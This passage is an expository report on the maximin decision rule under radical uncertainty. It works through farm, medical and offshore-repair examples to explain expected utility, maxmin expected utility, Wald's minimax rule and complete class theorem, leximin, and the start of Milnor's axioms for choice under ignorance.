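# Maximin under radical uncertainty: the case for the rule and the theorems that might justify it

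## What maximin says and what a justification would have to show

Maximin is a rule for choosing between options whose results depend on facts the agent does not know. The agent finds the worst possible result of each option and picks the option whose worst result is best. Statisticians who state results as losses call the same rule minimax, because the agent minimises her largest possible loss. Under the standard theory of rational choice, the agent instead weights each result by its probability and picks the option with the highest average. That theory rests on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It requires probabilities wherever the choice depends on something unknown, whereas maximin in its simplest form uses none. Since the 1940s, statisticians, economists and philosophers have argued over whether maximin is rational for an agent who has no probabilities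 she trusts, and whether a theorem could support it as von Neumann and Morgenstern's supports the standard theory.

### One decision under three rules

Decision theorists describe a choice in terms of states, acts and outcomes. A state is a way the world could be that the agent cannot control. An act is one of her options, and it assigns an outcome to every state. The utility of an outcome is a number that measures how much she values it.

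Suppose a farmer has to sow a field before she knows whether the season will be wet or dry. The first two columns of numbers give the utility of each harvest, and the other columns are calculated from them.

| Act | Wet season | Dry season | Expected utility if wet has probability 0.6 | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maize | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Sorghum | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
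| Beans | 8 | 2 | 5.6 | 2 | 2 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A farmer who gives a wet season probability 0.6 values maize at 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, and she sows it if she maximizes expected utility. Under maximin, she ignores the probabilities, compares the worst entries in the three rows (0, 4 and 2), and sows sorghum. Minimax regret uses the regret of an act in a state, which is the gap between its utility and that of the best act in the same state. Sorghum has a regret of 10 − 4 = 6 in a wet season and none in a dry one. Beans have the smallest maximum regret, so a farmer who follows minimax regret sows them.

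Maximin uses only the order of the outcomes, so it would still select sorghum if maize's wet-season harvest rose from 10 to 1,000. Expected utility and regret also depend on how large the differences in utility between outcomes are.

The farmer's choice of sorghum does not show that she is following maximin, because sorghum also has the highest expected utility for anyone who puts the probability of a wet season below one third. Beans are best between one third and one half, and maize above that. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem shows more generally that, under certain conditions, every undominated option maximises expected utility for some probability distribution. The theorems in this field concern whole preference orderings because we can only tell the rules apart by looking at how an agent ranks many acts.

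### The worst state and the worst distribution

Two rules are called maximin. Maximin over outcomes, the rule used to pick sorghum, ranks each option by its outcome in its worst state. Maxmin expected utility ranks each option by its expected utility under its worst probability distribution, and is meant for an agent who knows something about the probabilities but not their exact values.

Such an agent's beliefs take the form of a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions over the states. "Convex" means that the set contains every weighted average of its members, and "closed" that it contains its own boundary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) offers the picture of a committee in which each distribution is the opinion of one member. Write EU_p(f) for the expected utility of act f under distribution p, that is, the sum over all states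 s of p(s) × u(f(s)). Maxmin expected utility then gives f the value

V(f) = the minimum of EU_p(f) over all p in the credal set C,

and tells the agent to choose the act with the highest V. Statisticians know the rule as Γ-maximin.

Suppose the farmer believes only that the probability of a wet season is between 0.4 and 0.7. All three crops do at least as well in a wet season as in a dry one, so 0.4 is the worst case for each. At 0.4, the expected utility is 4 for maize, 4 for sorghum and 4.4 for beans. If she picks the crop with the highest worst-case expected utility, she sows beans, whereas she chose sorghum under maximin over outcomes and maize when she maximized expected utility at 0.6.

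Both of those other answers are special cases of the same formula. If C is the set of all distributions, V(f) is the utility of f in its worst state, and the rule is maximin over outcomes. This is because an average is never below the smallest of the numbers averaged, so no distribution can push the expected utility of an act below its utility in its worst state, and the distribution that puts probability 1 on that state makes the two equal. A teaching diagram in Quaeghebeur (2026), *Imprecise probability foundations*, illustrates this. It shows all distributions over three outcomes as the points of a triangle, with the distributions that make one outcome certain at the corners. Expected utility changes at a constant rate along any straight line across the triangle, so its lowest value lies at a corner. If C has only one member, V(f) is ordinary expected utility. Hill (2018), in *Decision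 under Uncertainty*, accordingly treats Bayesianism, the view that rational beliefs take the form of one probability distribution, as the case of a set with a single member.

The farmer's crops hide one feature of the rule, because all of them have the same worst distribution. In general it varies from act to act. Quaeghebeur has an example about a disease with two treatments, whose effectiveness depends on the patient's blood group:

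| Treatment | Group A | Group B | Group AB | Group O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

An expensive test on a sample of eight people finds three with blood group A, two with B, one with AB and two with O. If these frequencies are used as probabilities, treatment 2 has a higher expected effectiveness than treatment 1 (0.4625 against 0.45). A cheap test cannot distinguish A from B and shows only that five of the eight have one or the other, so the data fit many distributions. Treatment 1 is least effective if all five have group A, and treatment 2 if all five have group B. The expected effectiveness is 0.425 in both cases, so an agent who follows maxmin expected utility is indifferent between the treatments, even though the two values come from different distributions.

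### Risk and radical uncertainty

With the expensive test the doctor faces risk, because she has probabilities and can calculate with them. The economist Frank Knight separated risk in this sense from uncertainty, where nobody has given the probabilities and nobody can compute them. John Maynard Keynes drew a similar line in 1937, counting the prospect of a European war and the price of copper in twenty years' time as uncertain, but not roulette. In his earlier *Treatise on Probability*, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, he had gone further and doubted whether one can always say even which of two probabilities is larger. Later writers speak of Knightian uncertainty or ambiguity. In this report, an agent is under radical uncertainty when she has no single probability distribution that she has reason to trust. She need not be wholly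 ignorant, since the doctor with the cheap test knows a good deal about her patients.

An agent can be in this condition because she has little evidence. In *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, Gilboa and Marinacci (2011) describe an investor, Mary, whose beach resort will be profitable only if the climate does not change too much. She can learn from only one planet, which has had few past warmings. The record of those warmings is indirect, and they began under conditions different from today's.

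She can also have plenty of evidence and several models that disagree about it. In May 2010, Gilboa and Marinacci entered the details of an imaginary couple, John and Lisa, into five online calculators of heart disease risk. Both are 70, smoke and have the same cholesterol and blood pressure. John's ten-year risk ranged from 25% to 53%, and Lisa's from 11% to 27%. Results differ with the variables, database and estimation method that researchers choose. John could average the five figures, but he would need a reason for the weights. This seems the mildest of the grounds for radical uncertainty, since more research could narrow the range.

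More research may not help when the world is too complex for the agent to represent. Gilboa and Marinacci imagine a forecaster in 1900 who wants to predict in which of the next 200 years there will be a war. If wars struck independently with a fixed chance each year, she would have only one unknown number to learn from the data. But wars exhaust countries, frighten them or leave them wanting revenge, so independence is doubtful. Without it, she has to assign probabilities to all 2^200 possible histories before she has seen any of the data. Extending the forecast by a century raises the number of histories to 2^300, while the simple model still has one unknown. A Bayesian could still choose a distribution over the histories, but Gilboa and Marinacci object that the choice would be arbitrary and that it is unclear how she could learn from experience in a space that grows with the data.

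The oldest Bayesian reply is the principle of indifference, under which an agent gives two possibilities equal probability if she has no reason to favour either. This works well for coins and urns, where the possibilities are symmetric, but badly for Mary. If she puts 50% on a warming of at least four degrees for lack of a better figure, the same reasoning gives her 50% for at least five degrees, which leaves no chance of a warming between four and five. Spreading probability evenly over a scale doesn't help either, because the result depends on the scale. For example, the time that ice spends in a cloud is inversely related to the speed at which it falls, so an even spread over one is an uneven spread over the other.

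Another reply is that a single probability distribution can record ignorance. Suppose one coin has come up heads in about half of a hundred tosses and another has never been tossed. A Bayesian may well give heads a probability of one half for both, but her opinion about the untested coin will move much further after the next toss. Her ignorance therefore affects how she learns, but not how she bets today. She values a bet on either coin equally, while critics of Bayesianism hold that a rational agent may prefer to bet on the coin she knows.

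Even if the critics are right that an agent may hold a set of distributions, maximin does not follow. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares several rules for choosing with such beliefs, and they give different results even in the farmer's small case. With the probability of a wet season between 0.4 and 0.7, Γ-maximax, which ranks acts by their highest expected utility over the set, selects maize. E-admissibility permits any act that is best under at least one distribution in the set, which here includes maize and beans but not sorghum. An argument for maximin has to explain why the lowest expected utility should determine the choice, and the case against precise probabilities does not explain this.

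### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

One could ask the same question about expected utility: why should the average decide? Von Neumann and Morgenstern answered it for choices under risk. Their options are lotteries, which yield given outcomes with given probabilities, and they start from the agent's preferences between lotteries. Write L ≽ M when she likes L at least as much as M, L ~ M when she is indifferent, and {L, p; M, 1 − p} for the compound lottery that gives L with probability p and otherwise M. In the version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) the axioms are these:

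- Completeness: for any two lotteries, L ≽ M or M ≽ L.
- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Continuity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then there is a probability p for which M ~ {L, p; N, 1 − p}.
- Independence: for every N and every p above 0 and up to 1, L ≽ M exactly when {L, p; N, 1 − p} ≽ {M, p; N, 1 − p}.

The most important axiom is independence, which requires that an agent's preference between two lotteries stay the same when each is mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion.

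The theorem states that preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The proof works by measuring every outcome against the best and the worst. By continuity, each outcome x has some probability u(x) at which the agent is indifferent between x for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability u(x) and the worst otherwise. By independence, she can swap every outcome in a lottery for its equivalent gamble without changing the lottery's place in her ranking. After the swaps, only the best and worst outcomes remain, and the chance of the best is the sum of each original outcome's probability times its u-value, which is the original lottery's expected utility. Independence also ensures that she prefers a higher chance of the best outcome to a lower one.

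The agent's preferences fix u except for the choice of zero and unit, which is free, as it is with temperature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* has an example with holidays in Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff, in rising order of preference. If a traveller is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up her scale. Its utility is 3/4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 4 on a scale from 1 to 5.

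All this assumes that the lotteries come with their probabilities. Leonard Savage removed the assumption in 1954. His acts assign outcomes to states, without probabilities, and his axioms include a relative of independence, the sure-thing principle, which requires the agent to compare two acts only on the states where their outcomes differ. He used her preferences between bets to determine which events she considers more likely, and from that ranking he derived a unique probability distribution along with the utility function. In 1963 Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann found a shorter route, which most later work on maximin follows. In their setting an act assigns a lottery to each state, so the farmer's harvest might depend on the weather and then on the toss of a coin. Two acts can therefore be mixed state by state. An equal mixture of f and g is the act that yields, in every state, an even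 chance of f's lottery and g's lottery. Anscombe and Aumann applied close relatives of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms to these acts. They added monotonicity, which requires the agent to weakly prefer an act that does at least as well in every state, and the condition that she is not indifferent between all acts. From these axioms they derived a utility function and a unique probability distribution over the states.

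This result is uncomfortable for an agent under radical uncertainty, because she must either choose as though she had settled on probabilities she doesn't know or violate an axiom. Gilboa and Marinacci object that the axioms may give her a reason to adopt a probability distribution but don't determine which one. They ask how rational it is to base an important decision on beliefs she picked arbitrarily.

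An agent who follows maximin violates independence, as the blood-group example shows. With the cheap test, both treatments have a lowest expected effectiveness of 0.425, so she is indifferent between them. Independence requires her to remain indifferent when each is mixed half and half with treatment 2. Treatment 2 mixed with itself still has a lowest expected effectiveness of 0.425. Treatment 1 mixed with treatment 2 (the doctor tosses a coin for each patient) has an effectiveness of 0.45 for both group A and group B. It therefore no longer matters how the five people divide between the groups, and the expected effectiveness is about 0.456 under every distribution that fits the data, so she strictly prefers the coin toss. Whether this is a mistake or sensible hedging, a defender of maximin has to give up full independence and find something to put in its place.

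### The tests for a justification

One can defend a decision rule without axioms by arguing for its formula directly, for instance by showing that agents who follow it do well in the long run. A justification in the style of von Neumann and Morgenstern starts from preferences instead, and it has to pass three tests to match their result.

The axioms must hold exactly when the agent follows the rule. If some agents who follow maximin violate an axiom, an argument for the axioms supports some narrower rule. If some agents satisfy the axioms without following maximin, an argument for the axioms does not establish maximin. Monotonicity and transitivity, for example, hold for both maximin and expected utility, so they give no reason to prefer one to the other.

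The theorem must also pin down the agent's credal set, as Savage's theorem pins down a distribution. This is why the definition requires closed convex sets. A farmer whose set contained only the probabilities 0.4 and 0.7 would rank all acts exactly as one whose set contained everything between them, because an act's expected utility under an intermediate probability is never below the lower of its values at the two ends. Preferences can therefore fix the set only if it is required to be convex, and the theorem that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proved for maxmin expected utility in 1989 fixes it in that form. It is less clear what the set describes. Hill reports that, among agents with the same utility function who follow this rule, one is more averse to uncertainty than another exactly when her set contains the other's. A farmer who acts on the range from 0.3 to 0.8 may know less about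 the weather than a neighbour who acts on 0.4 to 0.7, or she may know just as much and be more cautious, and we cannot tell which from their choices. Expected utility theory represents beliefs by probabilities and tastes by utilities, and maxmin expected utility seems to lose that separation.

Finally, a rational agent must have reason to accept the axioms. Otherwise the theorem only restates the rule in other terms. The well-known argument for transitivity is that someone who would swap A for B and B for C, and would then pay to swap C for A, ends up with what she started with and less money. There is no equally good argument for completeness, and the philosopher Mark Kaplan holds that an agent who ranks every pair of options on poor evidence goes beyond what that evidence supports. Savage also uses axioms that hardly anyone presents as demands of rationality. One of these, which he needed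 for his proof, requires that the states can be divided into events as improbable as one likes.

Some philosophers think that no theorem of this kind can justify a rule. In *Rejecting Representationalism*, Meacham and Weisberg argue that representation theorems, which connect axioms on preference with a formula, cannot show that agents ought to maximise expected utility. Such a theorem establishes that an agent who obeys the axioms chooses as if she were maximising some expected utility, but the probabilities and utilities need not match what she believes or cares about. A theorem for maximin has the same limitation, but it can still narrow the dispute by showing a sceptic which axiom she must reject in order to reject the rule.

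## Wald's minimax rule and the complete class theorem, 1939 to 1951

Maximin entered decision theory through statistics. In the 1930s statisticians had separate theories for testing hypotheses and estimating quantities, and nearly all of this work dealt with single-stage experiments. Abraham Wald outlined a common theory in 1939 and spent the next decade extending it. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald 1950), he gave the theory its fullest form, recommended minimax with some hesitation, and developed the complete class theorem, which links every admissible option to a prior.

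### A game against Nature

In Wald's theory, the statistician knows only that the data come from some probability distribution in a given class. One of his examples is a buyer who must accept or reject a factory lot with an unknown proportion of defective units. She chooses a decision function, a plan for how many units to inspect and what to do after each possible result. For each possible proportion of defectives, Wald adds the plan's expected loss to the expected cost of inspection and calls the total its risk. A plan may have low risk if the lot has few defectives but high risk if it has many.

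Troffaes (2024), in *Decisions*, has an example small enough to calculate in full. A company may send a boat to repair an offshore wind turbine in the next hour. The trip costs €1,000 and the repair saves €4,000, but the crew can board the turbine only if the sea is calm. The company knows what the sea was like in the last hour. If the next hour will be calm, the last one was calm with probability 0.9. If the next hour will be rough, the last one was calm with probability 0.3. This leaves four plans, with these expected gains in thousands of euros:

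| Plan | Next hour calm | Next hour rough | Best if the probability of calm is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always sail | 3 | −1 | above 0.7 |
| Sail after a calm hour | 2.7 | −0.3 | between 0.1 and 0.7 |
| Sail after a rough hour | 0.3 | −0.7 | (never best) |
| Never sail | 0 | 0 | below 0.1 |

In 1945 Wald noted that such a problem has the form of a two-player zero-sum game, a type of game John von Neumann had already analysed. One player, whom Wald calls Nature, picks the true distribution. The other, the experimenter, picks a plan without seeing Nature's choice, and her risk is her loss and Nature's gain. If Nature picks at random, the probabilities of its choices act as a prior. The experimenter's minimax strategy is the plan with the smallest maximum risk. The company's results are gains, so its rule is maximin, which selects "never sail".

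Wald held that an experimenter who knows the prior should pick the plan with the lowest average risk, which he called a Bayes solution. But he thought that in many problems one cannot assume a prior exists, and that where one does exist, the experimenter usually does not know it. For those cases he considered a minimax solution reasonable in general. He gave little argument for this. He conceded that "we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" the risk, but said that since the experimenter does not know Nature's choice, it is "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if Nature did.

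The case for minimax is stronger in a game between people. Wald points out that if a game has a stable solution and both players use minimax strategies, neither can gain by finding out the other's strategy. That matters to someone whose opponent may work out her strategy and exploit it. The sea does not respond to the company's plans, so this argument doesn't apply to the company, which leaves only a general appeal to caution. But Wald also studied minimax because he needed it to prove theorems about admissible plans, and that reason doesn't depend on the reader sharing his caution.

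### The complete class theorem for finitely many states

One option dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. An option is admissible if no other option dominates it. "Sail after a rough hour" is inadmissible, because "sail after a calm hour" does better in both states. A class of options is complete if every option outside the class is dominated by some option inside it. An agent can therefore restrict herself to a complete class without doing worse in any state.

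By Wald's own account, his 1939 paper introduced risk functions and studied minimax and Bayes solutions, and the idea of a complete class came later, from the statistician Erich Lehmann. Wald's general results followed soon after Lehmann's paper. *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (Wald 1947) contains an early one. Troffaes, however, dates Wald's theorem to 1939.

The simplest version of the theorem assumes finitely many states and finitely many acts (or plans), and lets the agent randomise among them. Under these conditions:

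- Every admissible option maximises expected utility for some prior.
- Every option that maximises expected utility for a prior with a positive probability for each state is admissible.

The second statement is easy to prove. An option that dominated the chosen one would do better in some state with positive probability and worse in none, so it would have a higher expected utility.

For the first statement, take an admissible option with utilities x = (x_1, …, x_n) in the n states, and let R be the set of all such lists that the agent can achieve. R is convex because she can randomise. If she picks option f with probability q and option g otherwise, her expected utility in each state is q times f's utility plus (1 − q) times g's, so she can reach every point on the line segment between their lists. Let Q be the set of lists that are higher than x in every state. Q is also convex, and it shares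 no point with R, because any shared point would dominate x and the option would not be admissible.

By the separating hyperplane theorem, a flat surface (a line when there are two states) runs between two convex sets that have no point in common. So there are weights p_1, …, p_n, not all zero, and a number c such that

p_1 r_1 + … + p_n r_n ≤ c for every r in R, and

p_1 y_1 + … + p_n y_n ≥ c for every y in Q.

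None of the weights is negative, because if p_1 were, we could raise y_1 without leaving Q until the sum fell below c. We can therefore divide the weights and c by the weights' total, which turns the weights into a probability distribution. Since x lies in R and Q has points arbitrarily close to x, the expected utility of x under this distribution is exactly c, and no point in R has a higher expected utility. The prior is the normal to the surface, the direction at right angles to it.

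Every inadmissible option is dominated by an admissible one, so the admissible options form a complete class. To find an admissible option that dominates a given inadmissible one, take the list with the largest sum among the achievable lists that are at least as good as the inadmissible option in every state. This list is admissible because any list that dominated it would have a larger sum.

The proof fails without randomisation. In *Complete Class*, Abram Demski gives the example of three acts worth (2, 2), (1, 10) and (10, 1) in two states. None of them dominates another, yet no prior makes (2, 2) best, because one of the other two always has an expected utility of at least 5.5. If the agent may toss a coin between those two, her expected utility is 5.5 in both states, so the coin toss dominates (2, 2). An agent who cannot randomise would choose (2, 2) under maximin, which isn't a Bayes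 solution for any prior.

Wald proved his theorem differently, and his proof shows why he needed minimax. Suppose that an option g is not best for any prior. Define each option's score in a state as its utility there minus g's, so that g scores zero in every state, and let f be the maximin option under these scores. Since g's lowest score is zero, f's lowest score is at least zero. A maximin option is also best for some prior (the proof is below), and subtracting g's utilities from every option's does not change which option is best for a prior. So f is best for some prior and g is not, which means that their utilities differ in at least one state. Since f never does worse than g, it must do better in that state, and so f dominates g.

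### Infinitely many states or acts

Most statistical problems have infinitely many possible distributions, and then an admissible option need not be best for any prior. Suppose a statistician has one measurement of an unknown quantity, with a normally distributed error of variance 1, and her loss is the square of her mistake. Reporting the measurement is admissible, and its risk is 1 whatever the true value is. But if her prior is a normal distribution around zero with variance v, the Bayes solution has an average risk of v/(1 + v), which is 0.9 for v = 9 and 0.99 for v = 99. The advantage of the Bayes solution shrinks towards zero as the prior gets flatter, but no prior removes it entirely.

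Reporting the measurement is also minimax. Any other rule has an average risk of at least v/(1 + v) under each of these priors, and this bound approaches 1 as v grows, so the maximum risk of any other rule cannot be below 1. This minimax rule has no least favourable prior, only a sequence of priors that are less and less favourable.

Wald dealt with this by widening the definition of a Bayes solution. In the wide sense, an option is a Bayes solution if there is a sequence of priors along which its shortfall from the best achievable result goes to zero. He proved that such options form a complete class if a countable set of distributions approximates all the others and the experimenter's strategies are what he calls weakly compact. Roughly, this means that whenever the risks of a sequence of strategies approach a limit, some available strategy does at least as well as that limit. To show that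 solutions for single priors are enough, he also needed the set of distributions to be compact, meaning roughly that it contains its own limits and does not run off to infinity. Wald (1949), in an article also titled *Statistical Decision Functions*, notes that the normal distributions with unit variance, which the measurement example uses, fail this condition.

The conditions on the experimenter's options also matter. One of Wald's examples has a single state and an endless list of options with losses 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Every option is inadmissible because the next one is better. In another example, each player names a whole number and the higher number wins. However a player randomizes, an opponent who knows the method can win almost every time by naming a large enough number, so the game has no stable solution.

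*What finite-additivity can add to decision theory* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2019) gives a less artificial failure. A forecaster states a probability for an event and another for its complement. Her loss is the usual squared error for each forecast, plus a penalty of 0.5 for each forecast on the wrong side of one half. If she forecasts slightly more than one half for the event, her loss is close to 0.5 if it happens and close to 1.5 if it doesn't. She can get as close to those losses as she likes but can't reach them, because at exactly one half her loss jumps to 1 in both cases. Many of her options are therefore inadmissible even though no admissible option dominates them.

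Schervish and colleagues fill the gap with probabilities that are only finitely additive, meaning that they add up over finitely many separate events but need not do so over infinitely many. The forecaster can then randomise so that all the probability lies just above one half but no particular number has any. If priors may also take this form, and losses have a lower bound, every admissible option is a Bayes solution, a least favourable prior exists, and every minimax option is best for it. However, some priors then have no best option. Finitely additive priors can also be hard to recognise as beliefs, since one can give probability 1 to the whole numbers together and 0 to each of them.

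### The least favourable prior and the menu

With finitely many states and acts, the same kind of hyperplane shows that a randomised maximin choice is always best for some prior. Let v be the highest utility the agent can guarantee, and let m be an option that guarantees it. No list in R exceeds v in every state, so a hyperplane separates R from the set of lists that do. Its normal gives a prior p* under which no option has an expected utility above v. Since m yields at least v in every state, its expected utility under p* is exactly v, so m is best for p*.

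This p* is called the least favourable prior because the agent's best achievable expected utility is lowest under it. Under any other prior she can still get v by choosing m, and perhaps more by choosing another option. There may be more than one such prior. For the boat company, every prior that gives a calm hour a probability of 0.1 or less is least favourable, because "never sail" is then best and yields zero.

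The least favourable prior depends on the options available, which is a reason not to treat it as what the maximin agent believes. Suppose she can choose between two acts, worth (10, 0) and (0, 10) in two possible states, or any mixture of them. If she takes the first with probability q, she gets 10q in the first state and 10(1 − q) in the second. The lower of these is highest at q = 1/2, which guarantees 5. The only prior that makes this mixture a best choice gives the first state probability 1/2, since under any other prior one of the acts is strictly better than the mixture.

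If the second act is instead worth (0, 2), the mixture yields 10q in the first state and 2(1 − q) in the second. These are equal at q = 1/6, which guarantees 5/3. A prior that gives the first state probability w makes the two acts equally good when 10w = 2(1 − w), so w = 1/6.

| Acts on the menu | Probability of choosing the first act | Guaranteed utility | Implied probability of the first state |
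|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) and (0, 10) | 1/2 | 5 | 1/2 |
| (10, 0) and (0, 2) | 1/6 | 5/3 | 1/6 |

The agent has learned nothing about the states between the two menus. The implied probability of the first state fell because the alternative act became worse. If the second act is worth (0, k), this probability is k/(10 + k), so it changes with the payoffs. An agent who really gave each state probability 1/2 would take (10, 0) from the second menu, since its expected utility is 5 and the other act's is 1.

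These shifts can reduce her utility if she faces both menus, the same state decides both results, and the utilities add. If she applies maximin to each menu separately, she expects 5 + 5/3, or about 6.7, in either state. She could have had 10 for certain by taking (0, 10) from the first menu and (10, 0) from the second. A defender of maximin can reply that she should apply the rule to the two choices together, in which case it selects the certain 10. That is a good reply if she knows which choices are coming, but it means she can't evaluate a decision on its own.

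So the theorem allows a single maximin choice to be treated as Bayesian, but it doesn't show that the agent has one stable belief behind her choices. It also doesn't select maximin among the Bayes solutions. For the boat company, "always sail", "sail after a calm hour" and "never sail" are each best for some prior, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer "never sail". The maximin agent may answer that she never claimed to believe the least favourable prior, and that her belief is the set of all distributions, which stays the same from menu to menu. But she then needs another argument for judging each option by the worst member of that set.

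### Dominated choices and leximin

Maximin can also select an inadmissible option. Suppose someone offers the boat company a free and perfect forecast. Sailing only when the forecast is good yields 3 in a calm hour and 0 in a rough one, while never sailing yields 0 in both. The worst result is 0 either way, so maximin permits the company to ignore the forecast and stay in harbour.

This is compatible with the complete class theorem. Staying in harbour is a Bayes solution for the prior that makes a rough hour certain, but the theorem guarantees that a Bayes solution is admissible only when its prior gives every state a positive probability.

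The lexicographic version of the rule, leximin, fixes the fault. It compares the worst results of two options first, then the second worst if those are equal, and so on. The forecast plan's results, from worst to best, are 0 and 3, and those of staying in harbour are 0 and 0, so leximin selects the forecast plan. Leximin never selects a dominated option. If one option is at least as good as another in every state and better in at least one, then its ordered list of results is at least as high at every position and higher at some position, so leximin ranks it higher.

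The repair creates a problem for anyone who wants a representation theorem. Suppose the forecast plan, worth (3, 0), is compared with a certain payment of the same amount in both states. Leximin ranks any positive payment above the plan, however small the payment is, but ranks the plan higher if the payment is zero. The ranking is therefore not continuous, and no formula that gives each act a single number can reproduce it. Maximin does have such a formula, which scores each act by its worst utility.

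Leximin also depends on how finely the agent divides the states. It selects an act worth (1, 5) over one worth (4, 1), because their worst results are equal and 5 is more than 4. If she splits the first state in two, say by whether a coin that affects nothing lands heads, the acts become (1, 1, 5) and (4, 4, 1). The second worst results are now 1 and 4, so leximin selects the second act. Someone who only has to choose an act, not rank them all, can avoid both problems by discarding dominated acts before she applies maximin.

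### Savage's complaint

Leonard Savage reviewed Wald's theory in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* in 1951. He objected that the minimax rule, when applied directly to income, is far too pessimistic, and that nobody had given a serious justification for it. He added that in some problems an agent following it would act as though she knew nothing, no matter how much relevant evidence she could collect.

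The boat company is in this position. Suppose it could take enough readings of the sea that only one rough hour in a million was forecast as calm. Sailing only after a good forecast would then gain almost €3,000 in a calm hour and have an expected loss of a tenth of a cent in a rough one. Maximin still selects "never sail", because never sailing loses nothing in a rough hour. The company would make the same choice with any imperfect forecast, and a perfect forecast would only make the two policies tie.

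Savage thought the rule made better sense applied to regret instead of income. This is minimax regret, for which later theorists found separate axioms. With the original data, "sail after a calm hour" falls short of the best decision by 0.3 in either state, while "never sail" falls short by 3 in a calm hour, so an agent who minimises her largest regret sails after a calm hour. In many of Wald's problems the two rules agree. If a correct decision has loss 0 and a wrong one loss 1, as in the simplified losses Wald discusses, the best decision in every state has no loss, so loss equals regret. The rules differ only when some states are bad for the agent whatever she does.

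Another way to answer Savage is to keep maximin but give up total ignorance. If the company is confident that the probability of a calm hour is at least 0.2, it can take the worst case over that range only. "Sail after a calm hour" then has an expected gain of at least 0.2 × 2.7 − 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.3, which is better than staying in harbour. Much of the pessimism comes from including priors that make a rough hour almost certain, which the company may have good reason to exclude. Troffaes, however, motivates Γ-maximax, the optimistic counterpart of Γ-maximin, by remarking that even Γ-maximin still seems overly pessimistic.

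### The theorem as a foundation for Bayesianism

Wald used the theorem in a theory for people without priors, but some later writers see it as one of the better arguments for having one. In *Complete Class*, Demski compares it with the arguments that an agent without coherent probabilities or preferences would accept a series of bets or trades that is sure to lose her money. Those arguments depend on hypothetical dealings with someone who exploits her, and Demski sees no reason why she should base her actual decisions on such dealings. The complete class theorem concerns the decision she actually faces. If her choice is not best for any prior, someone can help her by pointing out an available option that is better whichever state is true.

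A foundation for probability should not assume probabilities, but the complete class theorem seems to assume them in two places. First, it takes as given the probability of each observation in each state. Demski removes this assumption by treating measurement error as part of the state, so if the true temperature is zero, a thermometer reading of one degree and a reading of zero belong to different states. Second, the theorem needs randomised options, and Demski makes the coin tosses part of the world in the same way. He argues that violations of independence then become failures of admissibility, so independence no longer has to be an axiom, but he only sketches this argument. He also sets aside infinite problems, though he notes that the case for Bayesianism is weaker for them.

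It is also unclear why the weights in the theorem should count as beliefs. The proof doesn't depend on their belonging to states. Demski himself points out that one can replace the states with people and the acts with collective decisions. The theorem then shows that any decision that cannot be improved for one person without harming another maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, which is close to John Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism. In that setting the weights are not probabilities but measures of each person's influence on the compromise.

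The philosopher Joe Carlsmith also counts the theorem in favour of expected utility, but with reservations. The theorem assumes a utility function, and it assumes that a randomised option is worth its expected utility in each state. It also does not require an agent who has probabilities to use them. A boat company that is 99% sure of a calm hour can refuse to sail, and its choice is still admissible, because "never sail" does best if the hour turns out rough. The theorem shows only that the company acts as if it had a different prior.

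Carlsmith also worries that admissibility may be too easy to achieve. For almost any foolish act, one can describe a state in which only that act brings an enormous reward. If the agent counts that state as possible, the act is admissible and maximises expected utility for some prior. The theorem rules out a good deal in small examples like the boat company's, where there are two states and we know what each plan yields in both. But it rules out much less for an agent under radical uncertainty, who can exclude few states and has no prior on which the strange ones are improbable.

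## Axioms for choice under complete ignorance, 1951 to 1979

By 1951 statisticians and economists had several rules for an agent in complete ignorance, who can list the possible states but has no information about which is more probable. Critics tested each rule on small examples, and every rule looked foolish in some of them. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, instead listed properties that a reasonable rule might have and asked which rules satisfy each one. He wrote the memorandum for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and a version appeared in the book *Decision Processes* in 1954. The memorandum contains what seems to be the first representation theorem for maximin.

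### Four rules and ten axioms

Write an act as a list of utilities, so that (2.5, 0) yields 2.5 in one state and 0 in the other. Suppose the only alternative is (1, 1). The four rules that Milnor compared divide over this choice:

- Laplace's rule gives every state the same probability and maximises expected utility. It selects (2.5, 0), which has an average of 1.25.
- Maximin, which Milnor credits to Wald, selects (1, 1), because its worst result is 1 and not 0.
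- Hurwicz's rule scores an act by α × its worst utility + (1 − α) × its best, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses the agent's pessimism. It selects (2.5, 0) if α is below 0.6 and (1, 1) if α is above.
- Savage's minimax regret selects (2.5, 0), whose largest regret is 1, over (1, 1), whose largest regret is 1.5.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed his rule in a three-page Cowles Commission discussion paper in February 1951, according to Pettigrew's *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020). The rule gives weight α to an act's worst payoff and 1 − α to its best, so it is the same as maximin when α = 1. An agent can find her α from a single choice. If she is indifferent between an act that pays either 1 or 0 and a certain payoff of 3/8, then 1 − α = 3/8, and her α is 5/8.

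Milnor's axioms take their names from a table with a row for each act and a column for each state.

- Ordering: the agent's ranking of the acts is complete and transitive.
- Symmetry: the ranking does not depend on how she labels the acts or the states.
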